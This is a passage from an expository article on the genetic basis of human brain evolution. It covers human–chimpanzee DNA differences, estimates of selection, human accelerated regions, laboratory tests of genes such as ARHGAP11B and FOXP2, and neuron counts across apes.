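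Some of the unmatched DNA does matter, though. Yoo and colleagues estimate that slightly more than 1,000 genes have been gained, duplicated or lost in each ape species relative to humans. Duplication also gave the human genome extra genes, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. A long stretch of repeats may have no effect, while a single extra gene or substitution may have a large one, so neither 1.2% nor 11% measures how differently the two genomes work.

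### Narrowing the count

Far fewer than 35 million substitutions affect human intelligence. The first row below includes every substitution, and later rows include only those in the human lineage that could matter more.

| Substitutions counted | Rough number | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between the two species | 35 million | Small, for DNA that lines up |
| Fixed on the human lineage | 14 to 15 million | Small |
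| Those that alter a protein | 20,000 to 23,000 | Perhaps a quarter either way |
| Those in conserved DNA outside genes, much of it regulatory | A few hundred thousand to a million | A factor of several |
| Protein changes that selection favoured | 3,200 to 3,700 | Older methods give 1,200 or fewer |
| Regulatory changes that selection favoured | Unknown | Possibly more than for proteins |
| Selected protein changes in genes active mainly in the brain | A few hundred at most | Could be far fewer |

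To find out which lineage changed, geneticists look at a third species. If a chimpanzee and a gorilla both have an A where humans have a G, the change probably happened in a human ancestor. The human and chimpanzee lineages each account for about half of the fixed single-letter differences between the two species.

Two rough calculations give similar numbers of protein changes in human ancestors. The consortium found that 29% of proteins were identical in the two species and that the typical protein differed by two amino acids, the units that make up proteins, with one change on each lineage. Across some 20,000 genes, that makes about 20,000 changes in human ancestors. The second calculation uses the 19 million bases of protein-coding DNA that Ying Zhen and her colleagues analysed in 2021. If silent sites, where a substitution leaves the protein unchanged, differ at the genome-wide rate of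 1.23%, the two species should have about 46,000 protein-altering differences, or 23,000 on each lineage.

Regulatory DNA is harder to count because nobody has a complete list of it. Geneticists look instead for DNA that has changed unusually slowly, which suggests that most mutations there were harmful and selection removed them. In 2023 the Zoonomia Project compared 240 mammal species and estimated that at least 10.7% of the human genome is conserved in this way. Protein-coding DNA makes up only a small part of that. If substitutions had accumulated in the rest at the same rate as elsewhere, the human lineage would have well over a million there. Selection must have removed many of these, but nobody knows exactly how many, and some conserved DNA may not be regulatory.

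### How many changes did selection favour?

Zhen, Lohmueller and colleagues (2021), in *Greater strength of selection and higher proportion of beneficial amino acid changing mutations*, estimated the share of protein-altering substitutions that spread because they were useful. Their starting point was a standard test that compares differences between species with variation inside one species:

α = 1 − (Dₛ × Pₙ) / (Dₙ × Pₛ)

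Here α is the share due to selection, D is the number of differences between species, and P is the number of sites that vary within one species. The subscript n marks changes that alter a protein, and s marks silent ones.

Suppose people vary at 50 protein-altering sites for every 100 silent ones. If only chance mattered, we would expect 50 protein-altering differences between humans and chimpanzees for every 100 silent ones. If there are 65, the test counts the extra 15, or 23% of the 65, as the result of selection. The reasoning is that a useful mutation spreads quickly, so it is rarely seen as variation within a species but adds permanently to the difference between species.

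Slightly harmful mutations can hide the effect of selection in this test. Many survive for a while in a few individuals, which raises Pₙ, but they rarely reach fixation. When the team dropped variants with a frequency below 20% to reduce this problem, the result was close to zero with the chimpanzee as the comparison species and −22% with the macaque monkey. Since a share can't be negative, the macaque result means something in the method was wrong.

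The team then used a model to predict how many protein-altering differences neutral and harmful mutations alone would produce, and credited the excess to selection. The prediction depends on population size, because harmful mutations are more likely to become fixed by drift in small populations. Earlier models had assumed that the common ancestor and the chimpanzee had populations as small as that of early humans, an effective size of about 7,000. Under that assumption, 11% of the differences were credited to selection. With more realistic sizes of 60,000 for the ancestor and 30,000 for the chimpanzee, the model predicted fewer fixed harmful mutations, and the share credited to selection rose to 24.6%. It stayed above 20% with other plausible sizes. For the human lineage alone, the share was 16%.

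The best reason to believe the new figure is that the macaque result, 26%, is now close to the chimpanzee result, whereas the older models produced very different results for the two species. The figure could even be too low, because the model produces a higher share when the ancestral population is larger, and Yoo and colleagues later estimated the ancestor's effective population at 198,000. But the model also assumes that mutations are harmful in the same proportions in both species, and an error in that assumption would change the result.

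If 16% of the 20,000 to 23,000 protein changes on the human lineage were useful, there were between 3,200 and 3,700 useful changes, or about one every 70 generations. Haldane's figures allowed 800 substitutions of any kind in 240,000 generations. The estimate is about four times that, even without regulatory changes, but it fits easily within the later, looser limits. It also depends on the revised population sizes. The older model's 6% would give about 1,200 useful protein changes, not far above Haldane's limit, and the still older estimates near zero would have fallen within it.

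Selected regulatory changes may well outnumber selected protein changes. In 2014 David Enard, Philipp Messer and Dmitri Petrov found that signs of recent selection in human genomes matched the positions of regulatory DNA better than the positions of protein changes, as King and Wilson would have expected. They did not produce a count comparable to the one for proteins.

Very few of the protein changes seem likely to have been selected for their effects on the brain. Around four in five human genes are active there to some degree, but most of them are active in other organs too, and only about one in eight is much more active in the brain than elsewhere. That group would contain 400 to 460 of the selected changes if they were spread evenly across genes, but they probably were not. *A Scan for Positively Selected Genes in the Genomes of Humans and Chimpanzees* (Nielsen, Bustamante and colleagues,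 2005) compared 13,731 genes and found signs of selection mostly in genes for immunity, the senses and sperm production. Genes most active in the brain showed little or none. Disease and competition between sperm evidently drove much of the protein evolution since the split, so the total for the whole genome is a poor guide to how many changes affected the mind.

### More selected genes in chimpanzees

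The first large comparisons found signs of selection in more chimpanzee genes than human genes, the opposite of what an exceptional burst of genetic change in human ancestors should have produced. Most used a test that looks for genes in which protein-altering changes have accumulated faster than silent ones, after adjusting for the number of sites of each type. Chance alone should make the two rates equal, and the removal of harmful mutations should lower the protein-altering rate, so a higher rate suggests that selection favored the changes.

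Arbiza, Dopazo and Dopazo (2006), in *Positive Selection, Relaxation, and Acceleration in the Evolution of the Human and Chimp Genome*, examined 13,198 genes and found positive selection on 577 in chimpanzees and 108 in humans. *The role of positive selection in determining the molecular cause of species differences in disease* (2008) reports 162 such genes in chimpanzees and 54 in humans. It also cites an analysis by Bakewell and colleagues, who used a quite different method and found 21 in chimpanzees and 2 in humans.

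One explanation is that chimpanzees had larger populations, in which selection works more efficiently. Another is that many of the chimpanzee signals were errors. The draft genome averaged fewer than four reads per base, and a misread base looks like a mutation on the chimpanzee lineage. Misaligned sequences have a similar effect. *Minus the Error* (2025) shows that such errors get past the usual filters and skew tests for selection. *Genome-scale detection of positive selection in nine primates predicts human-virus evolutionary conflicts* (2017) also attributes many of the higher counts in earlier work to false positives.

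The excess seems to shrink with better data. *Comparable Number of Genes Having Experienced Positive Selection among Great Ape Species* (2021) found similar numbers of positively selected genes in all the great apes, despite their different population sizes. *Human and Non-Human Primate Genomes Share Hotspots of Positive Selection* (Enard, Depaulis and Roest Crollius, 2010) found an unexpectedly large number of genes with signs of recent selection in more than one species among humans, chimpanzees, orangutans and macaques. A gene that was also selected in macaques is a poor candidate for explaining what is special about people.

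Chimpanzees may not have had more selected genes than humans, but nobody has good evidence that they had fewer. That counts against a burst of protein changes in the human lineage. A few changes could still have had unusually large effects, since these tests count a gene for digesting starch and a gene for building cortex equally.

The tests also miss most selected changes. A typical protein changed once on the human lineage, and one substitution, however useful, is not enough to show a raised rate. So the estimates of about 100 detected genes and more than 3,000 useful substitutions can both be reasonable.

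### Human accelerated regions

Researchers get a more promising list by looking for human accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other mammals but changed fast on the human lineage. To find them, researchers line up the genomes of many species, leaving humans out, and pick stretches that are nearly identical in all of them. From this comparison, they calculate how many changes to expect in each stretch on the human lineage. They then count the actual changes and keep the stretches that have too many to be explained by chance.

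Katherine Pollard and colleagues published the first list in 2006, with 49 regions. The most extreme, *HAR1*, is 118 bases long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two of those bases, although their lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. The human lineage has had 18 changes, compared with a predicted number of fewer than one.

Later searches used more genomes and looser criteria, and a list compiled in 2021 had 3,171 regions. A stricter search in 2023, based on 241 mammal genomes, found 312. The number depends on how conserved a region must have been, and how much it must have changed, to qualify, so "about 3,000" is the size of the usual catalogue, not the number of important mutations. The regions are typically a few hundred bases long and together make up less than a thousandth of the genome. Most lie outside genes, and many appear to be enhancers, which control when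 and where a gene is active.

DNA can change quickly without the changes being useful. When cells repair paired chromosomes, they slightly favour the bases G and C over A and T, which can spread a mutation whether or not it helps. Dennis Kostka and colleagues examined 202 accelerated regions in 2012 and concluded that this process alone best explained 19% of them. In 55%, change had been faster than the local rate for DNA with no function, which suggests selection. Other regions may have lost their function, so mutations there would no longer do harm.

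Yoo and colleagues also list 3,268 fast-changing human regions, up from 1,581 in older, less complete genomes. These should not be added to the 3,171, because the search neither required the DNA to have been conserved beforehand nor corrected for high mutation rates. Many lie in repeats and duplications, where mutations are common. The human regions make up about a quarter of the 13,128 that the team found on four ape lineages, which is no more than an even share.

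### Neanderthals and living people

Neanderthals are a closer comparison than chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated from those of living people roughly 600,000 years ago, and their DNA survives in bones. In 2014, Kay Prüfer and colleagues published a high-quality Neanderthal genome and looked for changes that living people share but that Neanderthals, their relatives the Denisovans and the other apes all lack. They found about 31,000 substitutions. Only 96 of these alter an amino acid, in 87 proteins, and about 3,000 might affect gene regulation. Larger surveys have since found a few living people who carry the older version at some of these sites, so fewer than 96 of the amino acid changes are shared by everyone alive today.

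At 26.9 years per generation, the 600,000 years since the separation amount to about 22,000 generations. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about four times as many generations as the effective population size, or 40,000 generations for a population of 10,000. Most neutral mutations that arose after the separation have therefore not had time to spread to everyone. Chance alone would produce a short list of fixed differences, so the short list doesn't show whether living people and Neanderthals had similar or different minds.

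It does narrow the search for anyone who thinks that a recent mutation made modern humans what they are. If such a mutation is fixed and altered a protein, it should be among the 96. Nathan Schaefer, Beth Shapiro and Richard Green estimated in 2021 that only 1.5% to 7% of the human genome is unique to modern humans. In the rest, at least some living people share more recent ancestry with Neanderthals or Denisovans than with some other living people, partly because the groups interbred.

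### Selection in the last 14,000 years

Ancient DNA also lets researchers track how common alleles were over time. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the past 14,000 years with 6,510 living people. They looked for alleles whose frequency had shifted steadily in one direction, more than migration and chance would explain, and found 347 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. Earlier studies had found about a tenth as many.

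Many of the clearest cases involve disease, diet or skin colour. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, for example, rose in frequency from about 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it helped against some infection. The team also found that alleles associated today with higher scores on intelligence tests and more years of schooling had become more common. They cautioned that these traits are measured in modern industrial societies, and nobody knows what effect the same alleles had in Bronze Age farmers. Small errors in correcting for ancestry can also add up when a score combines thousands of alleles.

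These results show that selection can act on hundreds of places in the genome at once. Fourteen thousand years is about 520 generations, and Haldane's rate of one substitution every 300 generations would have allowed fewer than two. The comparison is loose, because most of these alleles are still far from fixation. This selection can't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because it took place in one part of the world, long after people everywhere had language and complex tools.

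### Why "how many mutations?" has no good answer

Counting genetic differences works well for a trait like resistance to malaria, where one allele makes most of the difference, but most traits depend on many variants with small effects. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues studied 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height, which together explained about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry. Another study that year, of about three million people, found 3,952 variants associated with years of schooling, each typically associated with a week or two more school. Some of those variants probably act through parents and surroundings instead of the student's own brain, but intelligence test scores are also associated with many variants that each have a small effect.

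Small changes in the frequencies of many variants can shift such a trait substantially. For example, if 10,000 variants affected brain size equally and independently, and the larger-brain version of each had a frequency of 50%, selection that raised every frequency to 51% would increase average brain size by 2.8 standard deviations of its inherited variation. The average person would then have a larger genetic tendency than 99.7% of the earlier population. This shift would involve no new mutations and no fixation, so a search for substitutions would not detect it.

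Over six million years, many of these variants would become fixed, and new ones would replace them. The fixed variants would be among the 14 or 15 million human substitutions, but each would have had such a weak advantage that it would look almost exactly like a neutral change. Zhen and colleagues and others use methods with which they can estimate the total number of selected changes but can't identify them individually.

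Even a complete list of the genetic differences would not show how many were necessary. If thousands of variants can each make a brain slightly larger, selection could have produced the same brain size through many combinations, and luck partly determined which set became fixed in human ancestors. A variant's effect also depends on other variants, so a mutation that matters greatly in a human genome might do nothing in a chimpanzee's.

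## Laboratory tests of human-specific DNA

To learn what a genetic difference does, researchers copy the human-specific stretch of DNA into another animal, or replace it in human cells with the ape version, and look for a change. Several differences individually affect how the brain grows. The effects are mostly small or hard to interpret, and no animal has gained a human ability in these tests.

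### How the experiments work

Most of this work concerns the neocortex, the outer part of the brain important for perception and reasoning. It is about three times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Its neurons descend from stem cells called radial glia, which line the fluid-filled cavities of the fetal brain. A radial glial cell usually divides into another stem cell and a basal progenitor, which moves outwards and can divide again before its descendants become neurons. Small changes in this process can have large effects, since the number of neurons would double if every progenitor divided one more time.

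Adding the human version of a DNA sequence to a mouse, a monkey or a chimpanzee cell tests whether it is enough to cause a change. Putting the ape version into human cells tests whether those cells depend on the human version. The evidence is strongest when the results of both tests agree.

Researchers can't normally obtain brain tissue from fetal chimpanzees, so they use organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells in a dish. An organoid is a few millimetres across and has no body or senses. Researchers can use it to study how cells divide, but they can't test it for memory or reasoning. Comparing unedited human and chimpanzee organoids has revealed thousands of molecular differences. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, by Song, Greenberg and colleagues, points out that most of these differences are probably neutral and that such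 a comparison doesn't identify the mutations behind them.

The results also depend on how researchers add the DNA. Some experiments give cells many extra copies of a gene, which can make far more of its protein than a human cell would. In a knock-in, researchers replace the animal's sequence with the human version at its normal place in the genome, so the amount of protein is more realistic.

### HARE5: four letters in an enhancer

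HARE5 is a human accelerated region that acts as an enhancer. It raises the activity of *FZD8*, a gene for a receptor for Wnt signals. These signals help control whether stem cells keep dividing. The human and chimpanzee versions of HARE5 differ by four letters.

Debra Silver's group first tested HARE5 by attaching the human or chimpanzee version to an extra copy of the mouse gene and adding the pair to mouse embryos. By the end of pregnancy, brains with the human version were 12% larger than those with the chimpanzee version, according to Duke University's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015). National Geographic reported that the stem cells divided every 9 hours instead of every 12. But the review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the experiment did not control for where the added DNA landed in the genome, which can affect how active it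 is.

Ten years later, the group replaced the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version (Liu, Mosti and colleagues, 2025, *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*). In these knock-in mice, stem cells made more copies of themselves early in development and more neurons later, and the cortex grew larger.

The increase was much smaller than 12%. In the review file for *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, one referee put it at about 6% and another at 2–3%. Deleting the mouse's own HARE5 shrank the brain by 5–10%. The paper's first draft also reported 22% more neurons at birth, but the team dropped that figure because its stain mainly marks mature neurons, and many neurons in a newborn mouse are still immature. An increase at three weeks of age held up when the team remeasured it with a better method.

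The mouse experiment compared human HARE5 with mouse HARE5. The team compared the human and chimpanzee versions directly in cells. Human stem cells with the chimpanzee version produced progenitors that multiplied less, and chimpanzee cells with the human version produced progenitors that multiplied more. Each of the four human letters increased the enhancer's activity on its own. The mouse and cell results are good evidence that HARE5 contributed to the growth of the human cortex, though Silver calls the effects "subtle" in Duke University's *What Makes Us Human*.

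It is much less clear whether the larger cortex works better, and nobody has shown that these mice learn better than others. Activity in different cortical regions was less closely linked in the knock-in mice. Liu and colleagues describe this as greater functional independence, but a referee suggested that it might reflect lost connections. The team then counted synapses, the junctions between neurons, and found no overall change. But because the mice had more neurons, each neuron might still have had fewer connections.

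Other accelerated regions affect development differently. In *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, Mosti and colleagues (2026) found that the human version of HAR1984 promotes the production of neurons. Another group studied *PPP1R17*, a gene that lies beside two accelerated regions and is active in the developing cortex of humans but not of mice or ferrets. The Allen Institute reported in 2021 that extra amounts of the gene's product made mouse brain cells grow and divide more slowly. A large brain can result from a longer, slower period of growth as well as from faster cell division.

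### Branches on chimpanzee neurons

Accelerated regions may also affect neurons after they form. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Yin Shen's group compared neurons grown from human and chimpanzee stem cells. The human neurons put out several neurites, the thin projections that become a neuron's wiring, while the chimpanzee neurons had one or two. Gadye reports in the university's announcement, *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, that chimpanzee neurons grew many more neurites when the researchers gave them human accelerated regions.

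The title overstates what the experiment showed. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*, the group chose 20 regions, blocked them one at a time and measured the effect on nearby genes. It linked neurite growth to a single variant in one region, which raised the activity of the gene *SOCS2*. The human changes in another region lowered the activity of its gene, *NPAS3*. The neurons were also not part of a working circuit, so having more neurites in a dish does not show that a brain would be better connected.

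In an earlier study, *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation* (2021), Schörnig, Ju and colleagues found that chimpanzee and bonobo neurons had a greater total neurite length than human neurons during their first two weeks. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a cell can have few but long neurites. But ape neurons mature faster, so a comparison on a single day may partly measure differences in maturity.

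### Genes that only humans have

Sometimes a copying error duplicates a whole gene or part of one. The original can keep its old function while the copy changes. Song and colleagues count about 100 human-specific duplications, of which about ten are active, intact and present in every human genome examined. Three sets of these genes have received most of the attention.

#### *ARHGAP11B*: more progenitors

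*ARHGAP11B* began as a partial copy of the gene *ARHGAP11A* about five million years ago. The copy seems to have had no effect on progenitors until a C changed to a G. This change caused cells to cut 55 letters out of the gene's message when preparing it for use. Because cells read the message three letters at a time, the cut changed how they read everything after it. The protein gained a new ending of 47 amino acids, which it needs for its effect on the brain. *Human brain size gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* (2020), from MPI-CBG, the Max Planck institute where much of this work took place, dates the C-to-G change to between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago. The change would have been useless without the duplication, so the two steps had to happen in that order.

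The new protein works in mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and makes progenitors use more of the amino acid glutamine as fuel. Radial glia then detach from the inner surface, and each divides into two basal progenitors, which multiply further before making neurons. Because the deep layers of the cortex form first, the extra neurons end up mainly in the upper layers, which connect different parts of the cortex.

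Researchers have now added the gene to four species:

| Tissue | Dose of the gene | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse embryo | Temporary and high | More basal progenitors; folds in about half of the normally smooth brains |
| Ferret embryo | Temporary and high | More basal radial glia, a longer period of neuron production and more upper-layer neurons |
| Marmoset fetus | Close to the human dose | A larger, thicker cortex with folds, and more upper-layer neurons |
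| Chimpanzee organoid | Temporary and high | Twice as many basal progenitors |

The marmoset experiment is the most impressive because it used a primate and a realistic dose. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, put the gene into marmosets together with the human DNA that controls it. They examined the fetuses at 101 days, about 50 days before they would have been born, when a marmoset's cortex is normally smooth. No monkey was born, so the experiment can't show how the gene would have affected behaviour. Wieland Huttner, who led the study, said the team stopped at the fetal stage for ethical reasons and had no plans to study older animals.

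The organoid experiment is a closer test of what separates humans from chimpanzees. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022) injected the gene into chimpanzee organoids and marked the cells that took it up. Two days later, about 20% of the marked cells and their descendants were basal progenitors, compared with about 10% in the controls. When the team blocked the gene's effect in human organoids, basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

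This agreement in both directions is strong evidence that *ARHGAP11B* affects progenitors, but it doesn't show that the gene explains the whole difference in cortex size. Most of the experiments used one cell line from each species, so some differences could come from the individual donors rather than the species. The organoids also represent only a short part of development, and doubling one type of progenitor for a few days wouldn't necessarily double the size of the cortex.

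In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues bred mice that carried *ARHGAP11B* permanently. The mice kept their larger cortex into adulthood and adapted better when a memory task changed. This suggests the extra neurons can be useful, at least for something mice already do.

#### *NOTCH2NL*: later neurons

The *NOTCH2NL* genes affect when progenitors stop dividing. Progenitors have a receptor called Notch, which is activated by a protein called Delta on neighbouring cells. While Notch is active, the cell tends to remain a progenitor. A cell that has a lot of its own Delta receives less of this signal and is more likely to become a neuron. NOTCH2NL proteins interfere with the cell's own Delta, which strengthens the Notch signal, so the progenitor divides for longer and eventually produces more neurons.

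Two groups published experiments on the human-specific *NOTCH2NL* genes in *Cell* in 2018. Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted *NOTCH2NL* genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into organoids, where neurons formed earlier than normal. When they added one of the genes to mouse organoids, neurons formed later. Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues gave human progenitors extra *NOTCH2NL*, and each progenitor produced more descendant cells.

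The versions of these genes in chimpanzees and gorillas are incomplete and don't work. Fiddes and colleagues traced the difference to a repair three to four million years ago, when DNA from the original *NOTCH2* gene overwrote a damaged part of the copy. Some further evidence comes from people, in whom deletions in this part of chromosome 1 often go with a small head and duplications with a large one. The affected stretch also contains other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be the only cause.

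#### *SRGAP2C*: slower synapses

*SRGAP2C* arose by duplication about 2.4 million years ago and acts on synapses. Many synapses sit on small knobs called dendritic spines. The original gene, *SRGAP2A*, makes a protein that helps spines mature and limits their number. *SRGAP2C* makes a shortened protein that binds to the original one and disables it, so spines mature more slowly and become more numerous.

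Cécile Charrier and colleagues showed this in mouse neurons in 2012. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues found that mice with *SRGAP2C* had more connections between cortical neurons, responded more reliably to touch and were better at learning to tell textures apart. Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues did the reverse test in 2024. They reduced the activity of *SRGAP2C* and its sister gene *SRGAP2B* in human neurons and transplanted the neurons into mouse brains, where their synapses matured much faster than is normal for human neurons.

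These results suggest one way to prolong the period in which experience easily shapes a human brain. A child would benefit from a longer period only if it had something worth learning and adults who supported it for long enough, which none of the mouse experiments could test.

### *TKTL1*, *NOVA1* and the Neanderthals

Neanderthals also had *ARHGAP11B*, so it can't explain any difference between them and living people. Researchers have tested some of the few protein changes that do distinguish the two groups, and two of these changes have led to published disputes.

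The gene *TKTL1* encodes an enzyme that has the amino acid arginine at one position in nearly everyone alive, where Neanderthals and apes have lysine. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues added each version to embryonic mouse brains, and only the modern one increased the number of basal radial glia. It also increased them in ferrets. In human organoids, replacing the modern version with the older one led to fewer basal radial glia and neurons. The proposed mechanism is that the modern enzyme helps cells make fatty acids, which they use to build the membranes of the long fibres that basal radial glia need to keep dividing.

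Pinson's team concluded that modern humans probably produced more neurons than Neanderthals in the frontal part of the cortex. In 2023 Roberto Herai, Alysson Muotri and colleagues replied that some living people carry the older version of the gene and have no obvious abnormality. The gene is on the X chromosome, so a man with the older version has no modern copy to compensate. Pinson's team answered that it already knew about these people, that its experiments concerned the developing brain, and that whether the change affected adults was a separate question.

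The critics are right that the existence of people with the older version matters. If that version greatly reduced the number of neurons in a person's frontal cortex, doctors might expect to see some effect. Its carriers show that a marked effect on cells in a dish need not produce a marked effect on a person. They don't prove that the change does nothing, because nobody has compared their brains and abilities with those of enough similar people.

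Muotri was on the other side of a dispute over *NOVA1*, a gene that helps cells edit the messages they copy from other genes. Its modern version also differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2021 Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues put the older version into human stem cells and grew organoids that were smaller and rougher, with different synapses. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues, some of whom later defended the *TKTL1* work, objected that the editing might have deleted one copy of the gene in the tested cells. Muotri's group defended its cell lines. If the objection is correct, the experiment showed the effect of losing a copy of *NOVA1* rather than the effect of having the Neanderthal version.

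In 2025, Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the modern human version of the gene. Pups made slightly different sounds when separated from their mothers, and adult males changed their calls to females. This is evidence that the substitution affects the brain circuits that control vocal sounds. The mice did not start to learn new calls or combine them into sentences. The result is also weak evidence about Neanderthal speech, because a change that alters a mouse's calls might have no audible effect on a hominin's voice.

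### *FOXP2*, the supposed language gene

*FOXP2* has had a confusing history in this field. About half the members of three generations of a London family, known as the KE family, had severe difficulty making the rapid mouth movements needed for speech, and many of them also had problems with grammar. In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and colleagues traced the disorder to a one-letter mutation in *FOXP2*, which controls the activity of many other genes.

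The following year, Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and colleagues compared the gene across species and found that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee one at two amino acids. They also sequenced DNA near the two changes in 20 people and found an excess of rare variants. A selective sweep can produce this pattern, because when a useful allele spreads quickly, the DNA beside it spreads too and replaces older variation, leaving mostly new, rare variants. The team dated the sweep to within the past 200,000 years, about when modern humans appeared. Many people took this as evidence that one recent mutation had made language possible.

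In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both amino acid changes in Neanderthals, which suggested that the changes were several hundred thousand years older than the supposed sweep. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues repeated the search for selection with many more genomes from a wider range of populations, and found no evidence of a recent sweep. The original result was an artefact of the sample, which included few Africans. Populations that grew rapidly after leaving Africa have many rare variants, as they would after a sweep, even if selection favoured nothing near *FOXP2*.

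The reanalysis doesn't show that the two changes were useless. The traces of a sweep fade within a few hundred thousand years, so selection could have favoured the changes in an ancestor shared with Neanderthals and left no sign geneticists could detect today.

Experiments support a modest role for the gene FOXP2. Mice given the two human amino acids made different ultrasonic calls, and some neurons involved in learning movements grew longer branches. In a 2014 study by Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues, such mice switched sooner from working out a maze to running it by habit. Forming habits faster could plausibly help a child learn to pronounce words. Young male zebra finches copied their tutor's song inaccurately when researchers reduced the activity of the bird's version of the gene.

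Most researchers now regard *FOXP2* as one of many genes needed for speech. The KE family shows that damage to the gene can disrupt speech, but not that a change to it created speech. The gene's activity in the brain also isn't especially human. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) notes that it is active in more layers of the cortex in primates, including humans, than in other mammals.

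The DNA around *FOXP2* may still contain something important. Song and colleagues note that people outside Africa have no Neanderthal DNA in a large region that includes the gene, which might mean that selection removed it. But the region is large enough that any selection may have acted on something other than *FOXP2*.

### From single changes to a human brain

If HARE5 alone increases the cortex by 6%, nineteen changes of that size would triple it, assuming their effects multiply. At 2.5% each, it would take 45. Selection could easily have fixed that many mutations since the split. So the known effects are about the right size for a threefold difference in cortex size to have built up gradually, without one dramatic mutation.

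The calculation could be badly wrong, however, because effects may not multiply. Two enhancers may both keep progenitors dividing, but only until something else, such as the supply of nutrients, limits growth. Changes can also cancel each other out. Whalen, Inoue and colleagues, in *Machine learning dissection of human accelerated regions in primate neurodevelopment*, predicted the effects of every human–chimpanzee difference in 2,645 accelerated regions. In 43% of the regions, some differences had large effects in opposite directions. HARE5, where all four differences act in the same direction, may therefore be a poor guide to the other regions.

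A result from mice may also fail to hold in apes. *ARHGAP11B* has different effects even in mice and ferrets. In mice it mainly produces a kind of basal progenitor that divides little. In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues found a marked increase in basal radial glia, which are common in large, folded brains (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, 2018). Mice normally have few of these cells. Human DNA that affects them could have no effect in a mouse and a large effect in a chimpanzee, or the reverse.

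The well-known cases are also unusual because researchers publish and publicise striking results more readily than failures. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* cites earlier studies in which mice with human accelerated regions had no abnormality attributable to those regions. Large screens give a better idea of how often a candidate has an effect. In one that Song and colleagues describe, researchers deleted 409 accelerated regions one at a time, and only 15 of the deletions affected the growth of neural stem cells. In another, only 20 of 6,358 stretches of DNA that humans have lost acted as enhancers in stem cells.

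The other candidates may still matter despite those low rates. Several enhancers often control the same gene, so removing one may make no difference, and each screen tested one type of cell for one kind of effect. Many useful changes may also be too weak to detect. Over thousands of generations, selection could favor a mutation that enlarged the cortex by 0.1%, but an experiment with a few dozen mice would miss it. Laboratories can find only the single genes with large effects, whether or not those genes contributed most to the evolution of human intelligence.

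A newer method may help measure the weaker effects. Researchers fuse human and chimpanzee stem cells into a single cell that contains both genomes. The two versions of each gene then share the same surroundings, so a difference in their activity must come from DNA close to the gene. Swapping pieces between the two genomes could eventually show which differences matter and how large their effects are, but only in cells. To test whether many human variants together change what an ape can learn, researchers would have to breed apes that carry them, and Huttner considers even a breeding line of marmosets with one human-specific gene ethically problematic.

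## Measurements of the brain: a larger ape brain or a different one

Laboratory tests of single DNA changes show how a cortex could grow larger, but an adult human brain reflects the combined effect of all the changes. Anatomists can measure that brain, count its cells and trace its connections, then compare it with an ape's. They agree that the human brain is much larger but disagree about how much its layout also changed.

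### Sizes and counts

Brain volume is easy to measure from a scan, but neurons are much harder to count, and most published neuron numbers for apes are estimates rather than counts.

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 cm³ (measured) | about 400 cm³ (measured) | about 500 cm³ (measured) |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion (counted) | 28 billion (predicted) | 33 billion (predicted) |
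| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion (counted) | 6 to 7 billion (estimated) | 9 billion (estimated) |

The neuron figures come mainly from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who introduced a counting method with Roberto Lent in 2005. Counts from a few thin slices can mislead because neurons are much denser in some places than others, so the method destroys the tissue's structure. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers grind preserved tissue in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and collect the nuclei in a known volume of liquid. They mix the nuclei evenly and count those in a few drops to calculate the total. An antibody that sticks to a protein found in most neurons then shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons. If a litre of liquid contains 2,000 nuclei per cubic millimetre, the tissue had two billion cells, and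 if half the nuclei carry the protein, a billion of those cells were neurons.

The human count of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it is the average of four men's brains, which is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, ranging from 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but that explains only part of the difference. Counts for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

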